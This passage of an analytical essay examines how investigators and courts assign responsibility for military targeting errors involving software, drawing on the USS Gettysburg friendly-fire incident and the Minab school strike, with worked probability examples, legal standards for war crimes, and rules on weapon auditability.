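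It is also unclear what happened to the people involved. Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025 after finishing his tour, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). Some outlets wrote that the Navy "relieved" him, which can suggest dismissal, but navies also use the word for an ordinary handover. A senior official told reporters that "accountability actions were taken" against the operators involved and that he felt no obligation to publish them.

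Some senior officers did accept criticism. The report found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its level of training. His admission is useful evidence because it goes against his own interest, but it does not show how much of the risk came from faulty software.

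### Putting odds on the main cause

Investigators can use odds to make their reasoning explicit. In a hypothetical shootdown, they start with odds of 1 to 3 that the main cause was a design fault rather than misapplied judgement. They then make two findings.

| Finding | Chance of it if a design fault was the main cause | Chance of it if judgement was the main cause | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
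| The same IFF fault appears on other ships | 80% | 20% | Multiplies them by 4 |
| Most comparable crews hold fire when they see the recorded displays | 40% | 80% | Multiplies them by 0.5 |

The new odds are

1/3 × 4 × 0.5 = 2/3

or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40 per cent. Misapplied judgement remains more likely to be the main cause, at 60 per cent. The multiplication also assumes that neither finding affects the chance of the other once the cause is fixed.

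The calculation fails if both causes were necessary, meaning that the ship would not have fired if either the software had worked or the captain had judged the evidence better. In that case the causes don't compete, and investigators should expect to find the fault on other ships and to find that other crews mostly held fire despite it.

Suppose investigators add the third possibility, that both causes contributed, and start with weights of 1 for a design fault alone, 3 for misapplied judgement alone and 1 for both. If both causes were necessary, each finding has an 80 per cent chance of occurring.

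| Explanation | Starting weight × chances of the two findings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Design fault alone | 1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 22% |
| Misapplied judgement alone | 3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 33% |
| Both necessary | 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 44% |

The odds between the first two explanations are still 2 to 3, but the third is now the most likely. The chance that the design fault was necessary is 67 per cent (22 plus 44, allowing for rounding), and the chance that misapplied judgement was necessary is 78 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because both can have been necessary. Neither these figures nor the original 40 per cent are shares of blame. An inquiry that looks only for the main cause would report misapplied judgement and might leave the software unchanged.

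In the Gettysburg case, the Navy officer's statement resembles the first finding, but nothing made public resembles the second. Any exact figure for the captain's share of the blame would therefore be a guess.

### The objection that the choice is false

Many safety researchers reject the choice between blaming the machine and blaming the operator. *Machine Failing* points out that software can meet all its requirements and still contribute to an accident. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. *Machine Failing* also argues that inquiry boards tend to avoid examining the design process because the officers who staff them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. It cites a study of military aviation accidents which estimated that 70 to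 90 per cent of decisions that affect safety are made at the concept stage, years before any crew sees the system.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. People and machines at several levels are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and each level depends on a picture of what the level below is doing. An investigator asks what the people or machines at each level were responsible for, what information they received, what assumptions they acted on, and why their actions seemed reasonable at the time.

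In one of her examples, American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The fighter pilots misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi. But the helicopters were also using a different IFF code from the one the fighters expected, and a different radio frequency. Blaming only the pilots would have left both problems in place.

The same questions give a fuller picture of the Gettysburg case.

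| Level | How it could have prevented the shots | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watch team | Question the "unknown" label | Did not know that IFF was failing |
| Captain | Hold fire or check with the carrier | Lost track of the situation; his team could not help him recover it |
| Strike group staff | Order the ship to hold fire | Gave no such order for almost five minutes |
| Fleet command | Delay the ship or demand repairs | Underestimated the combined risk |
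| Navy engineers and contractors | Fix the software or warn the ships | Ships in combat still had faulty Aegis software |

Shukla also identifies a weakness in how these levels fitted together. An officer on the Truman controlled the fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the missiles that defended the group. Under an arrangement called command by negation, subordinates could act unless a superior stopped them. This works well when everyone sees the same accurate picture. That night, the superior had only a minute or two to notice the error and speak up, and some of the systems that should have supplied the shared picture had been failing.

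In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the operator nearest a failure can absorb the blame despite having little control over the automated system. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Eyer makes a similar complaint about the Navy from experience, recalling that staff once used the phrase "the sacrificial captain". He argues that blaming one commanding officer spares everyone else awkward questions.

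Hodges fits this description only in part. The Navy's summary omitted the equipment, but the full report covered it at length, and officials discussed the software repairs in public. A ship's captain also has far more authority than the operators Elish has in mind, including the authority to set a stricter rule for firing when equipment is unreliable. The description fits better if, as Eyer wrote, the Navy knew about serious software faults and did not tell Hodges, because he could not have allowed for faults he did not know about.

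Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the line between design and judgement even harder to draw. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it in a simulated flight task, where some participants had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those participants missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice when reliable instruments showed it was wrong. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

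Breaking Defense reports that the investigators criticised people throughout Gettysburg's chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The jets had no friendly label, and the crew apparently took this to mean they were not friendly. That resembles the first error in the experiment, in which people overlook whatever the machine does not flag. However, a crew that has only a minute and has never heard of a fault may be right to trust a system that usually works. Trust counts as bias only if the crew had reason to doubt the system, as those who had reset IFF five times that evening did.

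A designer who knows that operators tend to trust a display can add a warning for when the display becomes unreliable. Leaving out the warning would be a design fault, while an operator who ignored it would be misapplying judgement. If Gettysburg's consoles gave the new watch no such warning, calling the result human error would not explain why the error was so easy to make.

### Discipline, repair and compensation

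Leveson's approach explains how an accident happened better than a search for one main cause does. But an armed force still has to decide whether to punish anyone, what to repair and whom to compensate. It can't decide these from a diagram of five interacting levels, so it needs a separate finding for each.

| Decision | What investigators need to find out | Evidence to look for in a case like Gettysburg |
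|---|---|---|
| Discipline | What did this person know, and what could they reasonably have done? | Console records, fault reports that reached the person, decisions of comparable crews |
| Repair | Which changes would make a repeat less likely? | The fault rate on other ships; replays with and without the corrected software |
| Compensation | Who suffered a loss, and who should pay for it? | Injuries and damage; the responsibilities of the armed force and its suppliers |

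The findings can also require different levels of certainty. In the invented calculation, there was a 67 per cent chance that a design fault had been necessary. That is ample reason to correct the software on every ship that has it, because the fault could kill someone. A 78 per cent chance that an officer's poor judgement was necessary leaves a 22 per cent chance that it was not, which many people would consider too much doubt for a serious punishment. Compensation may not depend on either figure, since a government can pay a victim without deciding who was at fault.

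Separate findings on the design and on people's conduct are also useful because settling one doesn't settle the other. If the Navy disciplines a captain, the software on other ships still needs repair. A captain who ignored repeated fault reports may still deserve discipline even after the software is repaired. The designer of a misleading display may have followed the Navy's specification exactly. The display then needs changing, but the designer doesn't deserve punishment.

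The same inquiry often makes all three findings, so witnesses who fear punishment may hide facts that engineers need. Besides using a confidential safety board, investigators can guard against this by establishing the technical facts from logs and replays before asking whether anyone should have acted differently, which also limits the effect of hindsight.

In the Gettysburg case, the Navy announced the repair but kept its disciplinary decisions secret. Outsiders therefore know that it spent money on the software, but not whether anyone faced consequences for delivering faulty code, cutting the joint exercise to two days, or leaving the new watch team unaware that IFF was failing.

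## What the law requires investigators to establish

The Navy could keep its disciplinary decisions over USS Gettysburg secret partly because the ship had fired on its own side, which seldom breaks international law. A strike on a school may well break it, because the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, protects civilians. A credible allegation that soldiers broke this law obliges their state to investigate. What investigators have to prove depends on whether they are investigating the state or an officer. A state can be responsible for a breach that nobody intended, but to convict an officer, a prosecutor usually has to show what that officer knew.

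### The duty to investigate

States must investigate alleged war crimes by their nationals or armed forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* traces this duty to the Geneva Conventions, which require states to ensure respect for their rules, and to customary law, the unwritten rules that states regard as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty as Rule 158 in its study of customary law. An American military instruction also requires incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict to be reported and investigated.

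Rule 158 doesn't list the evidence an armed force must keep. A force could field a targeting program that stores no scores or screen contents, and still meet its duty to investigate by conscientiously examining whatever evidence remained. This matters more for software than for bombs, because bomb fragments can survive for years, while the complete input to a language model may be gone within seconds.

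The type of inquiry also affects what investigators look for. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike is a command investigation under Army Regulation 15-6. An unnamed official told NPR that it would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026), who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that such an inquiry can't meet American obligations by itself, because the state must also prosecute where appropriate and make full reparation. Kumar notes that American inquiries into incidents from the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, examined the rules of engagement but not possible war crimes. If investigators assume from the start that the event was a mistake, they may never collect the evidence that would show recklessness.

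### Proving a breach by a state

To hold a state responsible, investigators have to show that its forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke a rule, but they don't need to name the person at fault. Fragments and video are often enough to show whose forces carried out an attack. The UN mission also examined a strike that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, Iran, on the same day as the one in Minab. The United States denies carrying it out, but *UN Report* describes evidence that the weapons were PrSMs, an American missile.

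Two rules matter most when a target is misidentified. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of precaution, in Article 57 of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. The United States has not joined that treaty, but it accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches the first rule, distinction. Just Security's analysis treats distinction as an objective obligation, so a strike on a school breaches it whatever the planners believed. The American position is that a strike complies with the rule if planners reasonably and in good faith believed the target was in military use. Investigators could prove a breach under the objective view with satellite photographs and a list of the dead. They need the target file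 to apply the American test, because whether the belief was reasonable depends on the information planners had.

To assess precautions, investigators also need to establish what was feasible. An officer with five minutes can check very little, while a headquarters that has had a building on file for ten years can check a great deal. As Kumar points out, the duty to take precautions can therefore extend to people higher in the chain of command who never saw the individual target. The Defense Department's law of war manual limits this argument, since under it "mere poor military judgment" is not a breach by itself.

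According to Just Security, the missiles that followed the first one at Minab may have involved a second breach of the duty to take constant care if nobody reassessed the target between impacts, or if someone knew what the first missile had hit. The main evidence would be the launch times and any images received between impacts.

How certain investigators must be depends on who is deciding.

| Decision | Standard |
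|---|---|
| A UN fact-finding mission reports a violation | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| The International Criminal Court (ICC) issues an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| The International Court of Justice finds a state responsible for exceptionally grave acts | Fully conclusive evidence |
| The ICC or an American court-martial convicts a person | Beyond reasonable doubt |

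The UN mission's finding on Minab thus meets the standard for an arrest warrant, but not necessarily the standard for a conviction. A claim against a state can sometimes succeed without direct proof. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice let the victim state rely more freely on inference because the events had happened in territory that the other state exclusively controlled, where a victim often can't get direct proof. A state whose civilians died in a strike could argue by analogy that it should also be allowed to rely more on inference when only the attacker holds the logs, though the case did not decide that point.

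### Proving a crime by a person

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) points out that not every breach of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. To establish a war crime, the prosecutor also has to prove a mental element.

| Mental element | An officer who approved a strike on a school | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Meant to hit a school | Yes |
| Knowledge | Knew that it was a school | Generally yes |
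| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk that it was a civilian building and attacked without good reason | Disputed |
| Negligence | Did not know of the risk but should have | Not for this war crime, but possibly for dereliction of duty |

Whether reckless acts count as wilful is disputed, and the answer could decide a case like Minab. The ICRC counts them as wilful, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, gave the example of someone who shells a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, without wanting to kill them. But the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC, generally requires intent and knowledge. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, by the law scholar Brian Cox (2021), questions whether the tribunals' decisions established recklessness as a general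 standard in customary law.

American military lawyers usually take "willfully" to mean deliberately. After a US aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call this a war crime because it reserved that label for intentional acts. Under the broader standard, investigators would also have had to ask whether anyone had knowingly taken an unjustifiable risk.

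Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it removes the mental element of the crime. An officer who sincerely believed that the school was a barracks didn't intend to attack a school. An officer who suspected that it might be a school and chose not to check has a weaker defence where recklessness is enough for a conviction.

Command responsibility can make superiors liable for crimes they did not order. The prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security gives a stricter test, in which a commander who did not know must have consciously disregarded clear information. The Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, while for military commanders "should have known" is enough. Both tests require a crime by a subordinate.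 There is no such crime if every analyst and officer made an honest mistake, or if software chose the target and nobody below the commander had a guilty mind.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge after Minab. The prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the service member intended to hit a school. The offence covers only service members, so it would not apply to a contractor's engineer or, in most cases, a civilian analyst.

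Each kind of evidence in an audit helps with some of these elements more than others.

| Evidence | What it can help prove | What else a prosecutor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon and launch logs | Whose forces attacked, and when | What the people involved believed |
| Target file and records of who opened which image | That verification fell short | Who knew that it had |
| Warnings, messages and screen records | That a person knew of the risk | Proof that the warning reached that person in time |
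| Test reports and earlier complaints | That a commander or buyer should have known of a fault | A link between that fault and this strike |
| Replay | That a fault or a wrong entry changed the output | That a person relied on the output |
| Explanations given afterwards | Leads, and sometimes an admission | Records made at the time |

### When nobody can explain the output

Suppose a program labels a building "military" with a score of 0.83, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic. Nobody can explain the score. If the screen showed nothing doubtful, the officer can say that the program seemed reliable and that there was no reason to check. A prosecutor who can't show what the officer saw will struggle to prove that the officer knew of a risk. Marta Bo, who studies international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, warns in the institute's *Three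 questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that such opacity could seriously hamper efforts to hold anyone accountable.

However, the prosecutor doesn't always need an explanation of the score. If the officer had learned in training that one label in ten was wrong, approving the building without a check looks much more like recklessness, whatever went on inside the model. In that case, the test report and the training record are better evidence than a heat map.

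If an officer approves 100 target labels without checking any, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent. The officer can be almost certain that the list contains a civilian building without knowing which one it is. A court that looked at the whole list might call this knowledge, while one that looked at a single strike would see a 10 per cent risk. It is unclear which approach a court would take, but investigators should record the size of the list and the known error rate either way.

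### How lawyers argue about Minab

Several legal analyses of the strike reach different conclusions from much the same facts, which are that a record was outdated and there is little sign that anyone checked it. The Just Security analysis finds probable breaches of distinction and precaution, but no war crime under the Rome Statute on the facts known early in the inquiry, because nobody involved appeared to know that the building was a school. More than 100 American international law experts wrote in April that the strike probably broke the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Kumar would include the Pentagon's decisions to cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm in that inquiry.

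A failure to take precautions is not a war crime by itself, but Bo argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the planners did not at least consciously accept the risk of hitting civilians. But this infers too quickly what the planners knew from what was visible. The painted walls and the playground show what an officer would have learned from a recent image, but not that any officer looked at one or suspected that the record was wrong. The reported warnings about old intelligence support her argument better, particularly if one was attached to the Minab record.

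She also said in March that systems of this kind can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to set them up properly would itself be a breach. Bloomberg later reported that, after the strike, Palantir added functions to re-examine intelligence, which suggests that Maven may not have had the right check in February. If so, investigators would have to ask who decided to use Maven without it.

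The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It based this finding on recklessness and, according to *UN Report*, described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". It said it had reached this conclusion without American answers to its requests for information.

Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) is more sympathetic to the report but argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

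An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't or can't direct it at a specific military objective. At Minab, the missiles were apparently precise and hit a building that planners had chosen because they believed it was military. The mission's label of "indiscriminate" therefore fits only if failing to verify a target can make an accurate strike indiscriminate.

The mission also attributed recklessness to "the US", but a criminal court has to find that a particular person was reckless. Perhaps one analyst knew that the site had changed, a database manager knew that many records were old, and a commander knew that staff were in a hurry. Together, these facts might amount to recklessness, even though no individual knew enough to be guilty. To prosecute anyone, investigators would have to trace which facts reached which person. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*,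 argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. One reason is the time it takes to trace who knew what.

### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some lawyers fear that autonomous weapons will create a responsibility gap, in which a weapon kills civilians and no person had the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argued in 2023 that this gap already exists with human soldiers, because nobody is guilty of a war crime when a soldier kills civilians by honest mistake. In his view, the gap is a concern only if it is larger with autonomous weapons. He also expects these weapons to select targets more accurately than soldiers do, because they don't have human emotions and biases.

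Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replied that the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) is false. She accepts that people are poor at some targeting decisions and that the law already leaves many mistakes unpunished. But armed forces mostly combine software with people, so errors are rarely purely human or purely machine-made. Programmers choose parameters, workers label training data, and the software's output then influences an officer's decision. Even a program that only proposes targets may leave the officer little room for real judgement. She also doubts claims that AWS are more accurate than people, since states haven't agreed on how to measure accuracy or how many errors to tolerate.

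Heller's test is hard to apply, even if the comparison is fair. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers kill civilians by mistake in 100 strikes a year and prosecutors can prove recklessness in ten of them. With autonomous weapons, there are only 40 such strikes, but prosecutors can prove recklessness in just two. The number of mistaken strikes for which nobody is convicted falls from 90 to 38, while their share rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Whether the gap has grown depends on whether it is measured by number or by share.

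Heller is right that an honest mistake shouldn't become a crime just because software contributed to it. Bo has the better argument about what to do next, because part of the gap comes from missing records. If an armed force stored the screen contents and the known error rates, prosecutors might be able to prove recklessness in more than two of the 40 cases. Better records would not close the gap for people whose contribution was too remote. A programmer who chose a threshold three years earlier and never heard of the strike probably lacked the mental element for a war crime, even if the logs record the choice in detail.

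### Rules on auditability in December 2026

No treaty requires a weapon to carry a recorder. The closest American rule is Directive 3000.09. Its latest publicly confirmed version dates from January 2023, and the replacement that the White House ordered in June 2026 is overdue.

The 2023 text requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and technology that the relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't specify which data a weapon must record or how long to keep them. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden attack are generally exempt. Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot broadly fit this description.

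Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to the treaty to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. American policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. These reviews can help an auditor because they record how lawyers expected the armed force to use the weapon. Use outside those conditions may point to misapplied judgement. However, the treaty doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers a program that only recommends targets. An auditor may also learn little from a review of the original software if the model has since changed.

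The European Union has more precise rules, but they do not cover weapons. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by face recognition, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone investigating a mistaken strike would want very similar information.

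The Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. A system that also has civilian uses can still fall under it, so an armed force might buy a product with the required recorder already built in. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so that date may have changed.

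International talks have not produced a treaty duty to keep logs. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American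 opposition. Even with a mandate, negotiations would only have been starting, and a duty to keep logs would still have been years away.

### Disclosure and independent investigators

After Minab, UN human rights officials called for an independent investigation. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the United States to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. Civil aviation offers a possible model. Under international rules, the state where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the states of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. These investigations aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States, the NTSB lets manufacturers contribute expertise but writes the conclusions itself, as it did after the test-car death in Tempe.

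The model would deal with the conflict of interest in a command investigation, and companies might be more open with investigators who could not punish them. But it would not satisfy the duty to prosecute, so a state would also need a separate criminal inquiry, with access to the logs and other factual evidence but generally not to confidential statements.

The need for secrecy is the stronger objection. Publishing why a civil autopilot failed helps other airlines, but publishing why IFF failed aboard Gettysburg could help someone attack another ship. A target file may also reveal an informant or a satellite's capabilities. Investigators with security clearances could see this material without publishing it, though the public would then have to trust them. An investigation can also disrupt operations, because staff have to give evidence during a war, even though troops can keep using the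 software once investigators have a copy.

These objections apply more strongly to some facts than to others. A full description of an IFF fault is dangerous to publish, at least until engineers fix it. An enemy would usually learn much less from the age of the newest photograph in a target file, from whether anyone opened it, or from whether a warning reached the approving officer. The enemy might still learn that a force relies on old images, but in the Minab case press reports had already revealed this. A law could require an armed force to publish a short list of such facts within a fixed time and give the rest to cleared investigators. A judge or another independent official could decide disputed cases, since the organisation under investigation has an obvious reason to call embarrassing facts dangerous.

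Such a law would bind only the state that passed it. The UN's civil aviation agency investigated the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 because the aircraft was an airliner, but it relied largely on American information about events aboard the Vincennes. Nearly four decades later, the UN mission on Iran asked the United States for information about Minab and received no reply before publishing its report.
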